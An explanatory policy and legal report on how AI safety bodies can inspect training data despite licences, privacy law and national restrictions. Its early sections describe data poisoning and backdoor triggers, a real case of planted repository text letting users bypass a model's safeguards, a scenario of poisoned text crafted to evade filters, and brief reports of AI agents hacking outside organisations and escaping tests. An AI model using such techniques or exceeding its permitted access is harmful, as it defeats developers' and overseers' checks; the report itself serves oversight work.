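# Inspecting AI training data when licences, privacy law or national restrictions limit access

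## What a safety body looks for in training data, and what limits its access

Training data is the collection of documents, images, recordings and computer code from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. Engineers run a learning program over the data rather than writing the model's behaviour down as rules. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts or imitates the data well. The data therefore shapes what the model can do and how it behaves, so anyone responsible for checking that the model is safe has a reason to look at the data. A safety body is a unit or authority separate from the people who build the system. It may be a regulator, a government institute or a department of the laboratory itself.

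A safety body often cannot inspect training data directly. A publisher may have licensed its articles only to the developer, privacy law protects the people whose details appear in the data, and a state may forbid foreigners to read what it supplied. A joint laboratory, which several states found, fund and supply with data, can face all three obstacles. One way round them is to give the safety body provenance records instead of the raw data, meaning the items themselves in readable form. Provenance records set out where each dataset came from, who made it, on what terms, and how anyone filtered or changed it. Whether they are enough depends on what the body is trying to find out.

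### Pretraining and post-training data

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns language and general knowledge from a very large corpus, mostly web pages, books and code. Meta said it pretrained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 85,000 years to read that much. Inspectors therefore can't read a whole pretraining corpus and have to rely on software, samples or someone's description of the data.

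Post-training uses smaller, chosen datasets of example conversations, people's ratings of competing answers, and tasks that a program can mark. It teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and adopt a certain manner. Each item influences the model more than a single web page does, and a team of inspectors could read a useful share of them. Developers increasingly use text that other models wrote, so a full record also has to trace which models produced it. Record-keeping is harder still when a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving marks, because the model is partly shaped by its own attempts, which exist in no dataset before training begins.

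### Reasons to look

The most obvious reason to inspect training data is to find hazardous content. A corpus gathered from the web can include laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens or recipes for chemical weapons, and a model trained on them may help a user who asks for such information. The developer can remove this material before training, but afterwards must either retrain the model or rely on its refusals.

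Poisoned data consists of items planted to give a model behaviour its developer does not intend. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might favour a government's political line, or write insecure code when it meets a trigger phrase. It might also pursue the attacker's interests without any trigger, though they expect this only from more capable models. An attacker does not need the resources of an intelligence service to plant such data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used in training its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage, but they can easily miss behaviour that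 depends on a trigger unless a tester happens to use that trigger, so the data is worth examining as well as the model.

A developer that collects data in bulk may unknowingly have material that is unlawful to hold or use, such as images of child sexual abuse, stolen records or pirated books. It may also have used lawful sources that it has not declared. The most awkward case for a safety body is training data that contains questions from the tests it uses to measure the model, because high scores on those tests then mean little.

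Finally, data can change a model's behaviour even when nobody inspecting it would spot anything wrong. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which researchers had to find a hidden objective in a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send the model questions did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, this result alone cannot show how much the data contributed.

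### The five inspection questions

These concerns come down to five questions that a safety body can put about any dataset:

1. Where did the data come from?
2. Did the developer have permission to use it?
3. What does it contain?
4. Is it the data on which the developer actually trained the model?
5. What does it do to the model?

A provenance record is the natural place to document where a dataset came from and what permission was given for its use. The record covers the dataset's contents only as far as its compiler noticed them and chose to write them down. Matching a declared dataset to a finished model requires evidence linking the dataset to the training run, which neither the record nor the data provides by itself. Reading the data may never settle how it affected the model, so the safety body may have to run tests.

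### Forms of access

There are several levels of access between seeing none of the data and holding all of it, each exposing more than the last. A public summary reveals the least, listing only the main sources and broad categories of data. A provenance record describes each dataset and usually stays confidential. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable provenance records, along with filters that search the data itself for poisoned content. But in an attack that Banerjee and Aarne imagine for 2028, intruders work out how a developer's filters operate, then flood public code repositories with poisoned text that passes them. The developer could truthfully record that it had filtered the dataset, even though the poisoned text remained.

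A content audit examines the raw data rather than a description of it, and the safety body begins one with a search index. The inspector enters a phrase, a web address or the name of a toxin, and the index returns a count or the matching passages. Searching works well for things the inspector already suspects, but poorly for a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows.

A supervised sample lets inspectors read a selection of items on the developer's premises and take nothing away. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes "clean rooms" for such work, physically or digitally isolated places where people can analyse sensitive information with less risk that it escapes. Sampling is a good way to find common faults but a bad way to find rare ones. Experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite suggest that about 250 malicious documents can be enough to plant a hidden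 behaviour. If a corpus of ten billion documents contained 250 of them, a random sample of a million would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of including at least one. For a 50 per cent chance, inspectors would have to draw about 28 million documents, and they would still need to recognise the malicious one.

A safety body can instead inspect the whole corpus by sending its own program to run where the data is held and return only the results. This requires the body to trust that the program ran on the right data, and the data's owner to trust that the results do not reveal the contents.

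A full copy removes most of those difficulties but creates others, because a second institution has to store and guard all the data. The copy may also differ from what the developer used. A commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset fixed in advance, partly addresses this by exposing any later change.

Published lists of what auditors should receive differ on whether they include raw training data. Brundage and colleagues list 37 kinds of access that a company might give an outside auditor, from model weights to board minutes and casual conversations with staff. The list mentions "training data summaries" within an entry on model specifications, but it has no entry for raw training data. They say the list is incomplete, though, and their glossary includes training data in "white-box" access, the deepest level, which auditors typically receive only when an audit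 must give high confidence. A taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues, which Goyal and colleagues cite, lists training data among the things an auditor might see.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether one form of access can make up for the lack of another, though they studied access to models rather than to training data. They varied how far an auditor could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. Queries and computing power mattered more than a view of the model's interior for estimating how differently the model treated two groups, but the interior view was decisive for catching a developer that passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to large ones. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about accepting records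 in place of data, because a substitute that works well with an honest developer may fail with one that manipulates the evidence.

### Three limits on access

Developers usually cite trade secrets and privacy when they refuse access, according to Goyal and colleagues, who also describe how narrow an inspection can be. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. Their questions, seven in all, were agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The founders of a joint laboratory could waive its trade secret protections when they set up the safety body. The three limits below are harder to remove because they protect other parties.

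A publisher that licenses an archive for training normally allows the laboratory to hold copies for a stated purpose and keeps every other right. If the contract does not mention inspectors, the safety body has no rights under it, and giving the body a copy may breach the contract or infringe copyright, unless a statute gives the body its own powers, as the EU's AI Act does for some authorities. Licensing is the easiest of the three limits to remove by agreement, because the laboratory can negotiate for inspection before it signs and pay for it if necessary.

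Privacy law protects people who take no part in negotiations over access. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Consulting or searching such data counts as "processing", so an inspector needs a legal basis for reading it, just as the developer needed one for training on it. Neither the laboratory nor the hospital that supplied a patient's file can waive the patient's rights. Health data has additional protection. The law does not forbid inspection, but it discourages the inspector from viewing more data than the task requires.

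National restrictions depend on who the inspector is. A state may classify documents as secret, treat showing them to a foreigner as an export, or require certain data to stay on its territory. Many states also share information under originator control, which means the recipient may pass it on only with the consent of the state, company or person that supplied it. Intelligence services call this the third-party rule. Breaking such a rule can be a crime. The state that imposes it may also have a seat on the laboratory's governing board, where it can resist any change.

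### Joint laboratories, proposed and real

Proposals for an international AI laboratory go back several years, and many are modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre whose members pool money for equipment that none would build alone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would have large computing resources and access to models under agreements with leading developers.

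That design provides access to models. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a single, highly secure, safety-focused laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Because every rival would be banned, a safety body would have few outside experts to consult and would depend heavily on what the consortium let it see. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes three versions of a "CERN for AI": one to train the most advanced models, one to build applications for the public good, and one to study how to understand and control AI systems.

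Two proposals from 2025 bear more directly on data. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, written for "bridge powers" outside the two leading AI states, notes that most of the data behind frontier models is already public. Members would add value by pooling data from particular fields and sharing the cost of cleaning and expert labelling. If so, the data that only a joint laboratory has would also be the data most likely to come with conditions attached. The *Blueprint* also counts strong data-protection regimes as an advantage because they win customers' trust, but the same regimes would bind the laboratory's inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines a partnership of the United States and its allies that could run as one "virtual" cluster across several data centres. If those centres were in different countries, an inspector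 might have to satisfy several national laws to examine one training run.

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the nearest thing to a real joint laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the non-profit laboratory will pool computing power, capital, data and expertise, with more than €1 billion to start. Its planned legal body is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which member states use to run shared digital projects. The EDIC still needs approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, which comments on an earlier plan with a very similar name, lists resource-sharing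 structures, security measures and agile governance among the things such a project has to get right.

No joint laboratory of this kind is running yet, so the evidence has to come from institutions that resemble one in some respect: bodies that oversee databases to which several states contribute data, courts that let one party's experts examine a company's training data, and researchers who audit open datasets.

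### An example with four datasets

A hypothetical laboratory founded by several European states illustrates the differences. Its safety body employs inspectors from all of these states. The laboratory uses a news archive and a web crawl for pretraining, and draws on hospital records and technical reports for smaller post-training datasets.

| Dataset | Originator | Condition on access | A concern for the safety body |
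|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed news archive | A publisher | Only the laboratory's own staff may use the copies, and only for training | Whether the laboratory kept to the licence |
| Web crawl containing personal data | No single originator; the laboratory collected it from millions of sites | The GDPR governs any reading or searching of the personal data | Whether someone planted poisoned pages |
| Hospital records | One member state's health service | The GDPR's stricter rules for health data apply | Whether the model can repeat a patient's details |
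| Technical reports | Another member state | Foreigners may not read them | Whether they teach the model something dangerous |

The health service has removed patients' names from the hospital records, but a rare diagnosis and a date of admission can together still identify one person. An inspector from the state that wrote the technical reports may be able to read them in full, but the colleagues she reports to are not allowed to know what they contain. They would have to accept her judgement without seeing the grounds for it, even though she is a citizen of the state whose data is under inspection.

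## Copyright licences and the legal powers of inspectors

The licence on the news archive in the example above allows copies only for the laboratory's own staff and only for training. Before an inspector opens the archive, the laboratory has to work out whether reading it makes a copy, whether that copy passes to a third party, and whether the contract forbids either. Copyright law governs the copying and sharing, but the contract applies separately, so an inspection that infringes no copyright can still breach the licence.

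### Copying, sharing and the contract

Copyright does not restrict reading itself, but a computer has to copy a text to display it. In EU law the right of reproduction covers copies that are "temporary or permanent" and "in whole or in part". *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) sets out this definition in advising the EU's Court of Justice on a dispute between a Hungarian publisher and Google. An exception allows some temporary copies to be made without permission. In 2014, in a case about a news-monitoring service, the Court held that this exception covers the copies a browser makes on screen and in its cache while someone views a web page. An inspector reading articles at one of the laboratory's terminals makes similar copies, but their publisher could argue that the exception requires a lawful use and that reading outside the licence is not lawful.

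Searching involves more copying, because the laboratory may have to copy the whole archive again to build an index. The results may also contain the publisher's text if they include matching passages and not just a count of matches. The Court held in 2009 that an extract of eleven words can be a reproduction if it expresses the author's own creative choices. An inspector who saves a sample or takes away a full copy clearly reproduces the articles. A safety body's choice of access therefore affects how much permission it needs.

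Giving inspectors the articles is less of a problem under EU copyright law, which restricts communicating a work "to the public". In 2020 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a litigant who had emailed a protected photograph to a court as evidence had not communicated it to the public, because the recipients were a closed group of officials. A few inspectors bound to secrecy seem to be a similar group.

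The licence may forbid uses that copyright law allows. Only the laboratory signed it, so the publisher would normally bring its claim against the laboratory, not the inspector. The publisher might also end the licence, and the laboratory could then no longer use the archive for training or inspection. A laboratory with hundreds of licences has good reason to refuse an inspector whenever a licence's wording is unclear.

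### Typical licence terms

A redistribution clause usually reads something like "Licensee shall not redistribute the Content to any third party". Many licences also restrict who may use the content ("only the users named in Schedule 1 may access the Content") and for what purpose, such as training a specified family of models. An inspector can comply with one of these terms and breach another. For example, an inspector on the laboratory's staff is not a third party but may be missing from the schedule, and checking a model for planted behaviour is arguably not training it.

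Some data owners allow recipients to share links or identifiers but not content. X, formerly Twitter, has long required developers who share large datasets of posts to provide the posts' identification numbers, which recipients then use to fetch the text. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, published its large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions. An inspector who receives only such a list has to download the items again. By then some pages will have changed or disappeared, so the inspector may not see the same data the model was trained on.

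Open licences cause much less trouble. Creative Commons licences, for instance, let anyone copy and share a work, at least for non-commercial purposes, on conditions such as crediting the author.

Commercial data licences often contain an audit clause, but it normally lets the publisher check how the licensee stores and uses the content, and gives a safety body no right to inspect it. Before signing, a joint laboratory could ask for a second clause, such as "the safety body and its appointed experts may inspect the Content to assess the Licensee's models". This clause should also cover any copies the inspector makes, how long the body may keep them, and whether its reports may quote them.

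Confidentiality clauses commonly make an exception for disclosure "required by law". That exception may be the most useful part of an existing licence for inspectors, but it depends on an authority having the power to compel disclosure, so a regulator's request without legal force may not be enough.

### Inspectors inside and outside the laboratory

How a redistribution clause applies to inspectors depends on whether the safety body has its own legal personality, the status that lets an organisation sign contracts in its own name. If the body is a department of the laboratory, its inspectors work for the licensee, so showing them the archive does not share it with a third party. The publisher may still have to add them to the list of named users and accept that safety checks fall within the licensed purpose. If the body is a separate agency, the laboratory needs the publisher's consent or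 a legal power that overrides the contract.

EFAI, the new European laboratory, is planned as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal person distinct from the states that create it. An inspector employed by the consortium would therefore count as the licensee's staff, while an official from a member state's ministry would not. The status of officials on secondment is less clear, because the ministry may still be their employer. A careful licence would define "staff" to include them.

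An internal inspector suits the publisher but provides weaker oversight, because the inspector answers to an organisation that also wants the model finished. The founders can give the head of safety a fixed term, a separate budget and the right to report directly to the member states. But the licence still covers any text quoted in those reports, so if a report quotes the articles at length, the laboratory has passed the publisher's content to outsiders.

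### Copyright exceptions in the EU

Article 5(3)(e) of EU Directive 2001/29 allows member states to permit the use of protected works for public security, or for the proper performance of administrative, parliamentary or judicial proceedings. The wording of this exception differs between countries. Germany's version allows individual copies for use in proceedings before a court or public authority, which fits a sample of articles better than an archive of several million. The archive is probably also a protected database, but EU law has a parallel optional exception for those.

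A national regulator investigating a suspected breach is conducting administrative proceedings in the ordinary sense. A joint laboratory's safety body has a weaker claim to be doing so, because its authority comes from a founding agreement and a routine check outside any formal case may not be a "proceeding". The body could try to invoke public security instead, but in 2011 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper could not do this on its own initiative to publish a photograph, because protecting public security is the task of states and their competent authorities. A body created by several states is closer to a public authority than a newspaper is, but it would still be safer if a national authority asked for the inspection.

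EU copyright exceptions must also pass a three-step test. They can apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder. The publisher would lose no subscriptions if inspectors read the work under supervision at the laboratory. A second full copy at another institution could leak and would be harder to defend.

The EU's exception for text and data mining may fit software inspection better. Szpunar quotes a definition of such mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, which covers a program that scans an archive for toxin names. But the general exception, in Article 4 of a 2019 directive, applies only to works that the user can lawfully access, and rightholders can opt out of it. A publisher that sells training licences will almost certainly have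 opted out. Article 3 of the same directive allows research organisations to mine works for scientific research, and a contract cannot remove that right. A non-profit laboratory might qualify if no company that controls it gets preferential access to its results. It would also have to argue that a safety inspection is scientific research, which is plausible for an experiment on how data affects a model but less so for a compliance check.

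The scope of these mining exceptions is still unsettled. Advocate General Szpunar treats training a language model as involving reproduction and examines whether the mining exception covers it. But he considers the training questions hypothetical in that case and warns that some of his views on them are provisional. An Advocate General's opinion also does not bind the Court.

### Exceptions in the UK and the US

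Sections 45 to 50 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 cover public administration, and most of them are too narrow for an international body to rely on. Section 45 permits anything done for parliamentary or judicial proceedings. Judicial proceedings include those before a person with authority to decide someone's legal rights or liabilities, so the section might cover a safety body that could legally order a model's withdrawal, but not one that only advises. Section 46 covers Royal Commissions and statutory inquiries, which are those held under a duty or power in UK legislation.

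Section 47 covers material open to public inspection and section 49 covers public records, so neither applies to a private training corpus. Section 48 lets the Crown copy certain works that it received in the course of public business. It could help a safety institute that is part of a government department, but only where the copyright owner supplied the work or agreed to its supply. It does not cover international organisations, because they are not part of the Crown.

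Section 50 is the most promising provision. Doing something that an Act of Parliament specifically authorises does not infringe copyright, unless that Act provides otherwise. Treaties do not change UK domestic law until Parliament legislates, so the treaty that founded the laboratory would not be enough alone. An Act implementing the treaty could solve the problem with one sentence authorising inspectors to copy training data. A general power to "oversee safety" might not be specific enough.

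US fair use has no list of eligible institutions, so an international body can rely on it as readily as a federal agency. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. An inspector uses the news archive for a very different purpose than a reader does, and news is largely factual, both of which favour the inspector. Copying the entire archive counts against the inspector, but not decisively. In 2014 and 2015, in cases about library scanning and Google Books, a federal appeals court found it fair to copy millions of whole books for search services that showed users little or none of the text. The court also considered how securely the defendants kept the scans.

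That reasoning supports a search index that returns counts or short passages more strongly than it supports a browsable copy on the safety body's own servers. The same court held in 1994 that a company's photocopying of journal articles was unfair partly because publishers had a workable system for selling permission. If news publishers began to sell inspection rights, the market factor would make inspecting without paying harder to defend. Fair use is a defence to a copyright claim, so it does not oblige the laboratory to open the archive. A US court may also still enforce a contract that forbids disclosure.

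Copyright is territorial, so a laboratory with data centres in several countries may need to check separately whether an inspector's copy is lawful in each country where it is made. A treaty organisation often has immunity from lawsuits, which stops a publisher from suing it but does not make the copy lawful or release the laboratory from its contract. Publishers might also refuse further licences to a laboratory that relied on the immunity.

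A negotiated inspection clause is the clearest of these routes for the news archive, and the fallback is a statute that expressly authorises inspectors to copy. The general exceptions are more likely to cover narrow searches and samples, and a safety body would have little certainty in relying on them for anything larger.

### Powers over high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act contains a statutory power of this kind for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 74* page gives the wording after the July 2026 amendments. Paragraph 12 requires providers to give market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules, "full access" to their documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets. Where appropriate, the authority can get this access remotely through a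 programming interface, so the data need not leave the developer's servers.

The authority may use the power only where relevant and only as far as its tasks require. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) point out in *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market* that neither the provision nor the Act's recitals specify when access is relevant or necessary, or when remote access is appropriate. A provider could therefore accept that the authority has this power and still dispute nearly every use of it.

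Source code for high-risk systems has stronger protection than training data. An authority must give reasons for requesting the code, show that it needs it to assess compliance, and either first exhaust the checks it can make from the data and documentation or show that they were insufficient.

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, also added Article 75a, which gives the powers of a market surveillance authority to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, wrote that the remit proposed at the time covered AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and AI systems that are part of very large online platforms.

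According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine data in any medium and take copies. They can order a company to retain data, appoint outside experts and, if someone obstructs them, call on national authorities and the police for help. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. An express power to take copies puts the AI Office in a much stronger position on copyright than a safety body that has to rely on a general exception. The power of entry would not cover a data centre in a partner country outside the EU.

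The AI Office can ask for datasets by "simple request" or by formal decision. It must tell the recipient of a simple request that they do not have to reply, though a false or misleading reply can lead to a fine. A laboratory that hands over the articles in the news archive in reply to a simple request may therefore be volunteering them, and the licence's exception for disclosures "required by law" might not apply. A formal decision would protect the laboratory better, so even one willing to cooperate has a reason to ask for it.

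### Powers over general-purpose models

Separate provisions cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie most chatbots. These provisions apply to large language models themselves, and none expressly mentions training datasets among the things an authority may inspect.

| Provision | Applies to | What the authority can obtain | Names training datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
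| Article 74(12) | High-risk systems | Documentation and datasets | Yes |
| Article 74(13) | High-risk systems | Source code, as a last resort | No |
| Article 91 | General-purpose models | Documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance | No |
| Article 92 | General-purpose models | The model, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | No |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | General-purpose models | Internal access, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, among other things | No |

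According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep. For most of these models, this includes the type and provenance of the training data, how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it, and how many items it contains. The Commission can also ask for "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance. That phrase might cover part of a dataset, such as all the items from one website whose owner had opted out of training. It is harder to apply to a whole dataset, because Article 74 lists datasets separately from documentation and Article 91 does not mention them.

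According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient to judge compliance or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives an open-ended list of forms of access, which may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Some employees can read the training data, so the Commission could argue that its evaluators may read it too. The provider would reply that Article 92 grants access to a model, which does not include the dataset, and that an implementing regulation cannot expand the law it implements. The provider's reading is closer to the wording of Article 92, but the Commission could still make its argument because the list is open-ended.

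The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that would record what evaluators do, which keeps the provider from learning what they are looking for. If the evaluators did reach licensed data, the provider could then be unable to show a publisher who had opened its archive. A licence with named users may require the provider to show this.

Article 74 may give authorities an indirect route to pretraining data. The Act defines training data as data used to fit an AI system's "learnable parameters", which describes pretraining data well. If a company builds a high-risk recruitment tool on its own language model, an authority could argue that the pretraining corpus is among the datasets used to develop the tool. The company would answer that the Act regulates general-purpose models separately, and that reading billions of web pages is not necessary to check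 a recruitment tool. If the tool's maker bought the model from someone else, the argument would be less useful in practice, because the maker probably does not hold the corpus.

### Scope, dates and use so far

A joint laboratory may be outside the AI Act for much of its existence. According to the scope provisions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. International organisations are exempt only in narrow cases of cooperation on law enforcement and justice, so treaty status alone would not take a laboratory outside the Act,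 though keeping its models off the market might. A safety body has most reason to inspect the data before training finishes, while the developer can still remove some of it, but the Act may not yet apply at that stage.

Regulators already face this uncertainty. In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. By contrast, Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If so, that power has to operate alongside the exclusion for development work.

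The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Digital Omnibus postponed obligations for high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that one of these, the duty of certain users to assess the effect on fundamental rights, applies from 2 December 2027. Until such obligations apply, an authority will rarely be able to call access to a high-risk system's datasets "necessary".

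The Commission has begun by asking for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". The Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity and safety practices, and more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The companies asked about copyright included some that had not published the training-data summary the Act requires. By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. These questions all concerned the companies' practices, and the reports mention no demand for a dataset.

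Staffing helps to explain why. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A team of 36 could search a pretraining corpus with software, but would struggle to do so for every major developer while also testing their models.

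### China's duty to explain

China's rules, like the EU's for general-purpose models, start by requiring providers to describe their training data. Article 19 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, requires a provider under inspection to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give "necessary" technical and data support, which may allow officials to ask for the data itself, although the article does not explicitly require providers to hand it over. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that does not lead to such a service, so they leave much the same gap before release as the AI Act.

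China also expects the contents of training data to be checked. A 2024 technical document from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, requires people to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen training items, of which 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software must check at least a tenth of the corpus, with a pass rate of 98 per cent. The provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire another organisation, so the regulator can receive the results of a content audit without reading the corpus. The method suits widespread problems such as banned political content, but it would probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents among billions. Even if it found them, they would barely change the pass rate.

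### Whether the EU's split supports relying on records

Inspection powers under the AI Act follow the duties that each part of the Act imposes. Training data for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and an authority can hardly verify that without seeing the data. Providers of general-purpose models mostly have duties to document, to publish a summary and to respect copyright, and an authority can check much of that on paper. For these models, the Commission starts with documents, can move to the model if the documents are insufficient, and has no express right to the datasets. This need not mean that legislators judged records to be good enough for general-purpose models.

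This explanation fits less well with the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which applies only to the most capable models. Poisoned data could create such a risk, and the documents might not mention it. An evaluator can obtain these models' weights and source code, which allow much deeper testing than conversation with a chatbot. But the Act does not expressly give the evaluator access to the training data that might explain a suspicious result. The auditing game described earlier gives some reason to think this lack of access matters.

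Inspectors who rely on documents also rely on the companies that write them. Uuk reports an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about computing power and test results. Fines for misleading answers discourage lying, but they don't help when a provider honestly failed to notice what was in its data.

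Legal texts are the best evidence of what an inspector may demand. The EU texts show that legislators thought access to raw training data was workable enough to require it for some systems. They don't show that inspectors who receive the data will find anything, or that the dataset a company hands over is the one it trained on. Legislators who left out a power did not necessarily think it useless, since they may have given way to industry objections or worried about cost.

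### Trade secrets and confidentiality

Technology companies objected to dataset access while the Act was going through the legislature. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou mention Microsoft and Google among those that feared for their trade secrets. The choice and mixture of training data can be very valuable to a competitor, and a company cannot undo a leak. But the objection concerns disclosure beyond the inspector, and EU trade-secret law already treats a disclosure as lawful where other legislation requires it. Legislators kept the access power and imposed duties of confidentiality to address the objection.

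The main duties are in Article 78 of the AI Act. Authorities must protect intellectual property and trade secrets, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documentation must stay on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it. Authorities may use information collected under Article 75a only for the purposes of the Act, so an official could not pass a publisher's archive to another department for its own use.

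Outside experts have similar obligations. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must check an expert's security arrangements and consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. If the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine, the company concerned has a right to see the evidence, which may contain other people's secrets. The Commission can then allow only named outside lawyers and experts to see the unredacted documents, if necessary at its own premises. By volunteering documents, a publisher agrees to this kind of access.

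These arrangements would suit a joint laboratory's safety body, which could adopt them by contract even where the Act does not apply. However, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite the concern of Busuioc and colleagues that confidentiality will keep information about AI systems from the public and hamper civil society. A publisher, for example, might never learn that an inspector had found its articles in a corpus it did not license.

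Critics of the draft Act also called dataset access unworkable because the data might no longer exist by the time an authority asked for it. The AI Office can now order a company to retain data, but this doesn't help if the company has already deleted it. A general duty to keep all data would prevent such deletions, but it would be hard to reconcile with data-protection law, which requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need.

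## Data-protection law and the inspection of personal data

The GDPR, which requires organisations to keep no more personal data than necessary, also governs inspection. Of the four datasets in the example, it affects the web crawl and the hospital records most. Before anyone reads either, the laboratory and the safety body have to establish whether the data counts as personal when the inspectors hold it, what legal basis allows the inspectors to read it, and how much of it they need. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, and to data sent to an international organisation or outside the EU.

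### Whether the data is personal for the inspector

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but removing names rarely makes a dataset anonymous. More often the result is pseudonymised data, which someone can still link to individuals using information kept elsewhere. In the example, the health service may hold a key that matches each record to a patient. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) is the leading case on what this means for a recipient without the key.

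The case followed the failure of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. Each comment received a random code on arrival. The SRB then filtered out duplicates and gave 1,104 of the remaining comments to the consultancy Deloitte through a secure server. Only the SRB could match the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, reprimanded the SRB for not telling people that Deloitte might receive their data.

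The Court held that the comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the protective measures nor identify the people who wrote them in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. A method of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The case concerned the regulation that binds EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definitions in the same way as the GDPR's.

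The same file can therefore be personal data for one organisation and not for another. Cuatrecasas' *Pseudonymised data in clinical trials* applies this principle to medical research. The UK regulator similarly accepts that data may be "effectively anonymised" for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone, according to Osborne Clarke's *IT and data*.

This helps an inspector who is looking for something unrelated to individuals, such as a dangerous protocol. It helps much less if the inspector wants to know whether the data exposes people, because the obvious test is to try to identify them. A record quoted in the inspector's report also becomes personal data again if the reader could recognise the patient.

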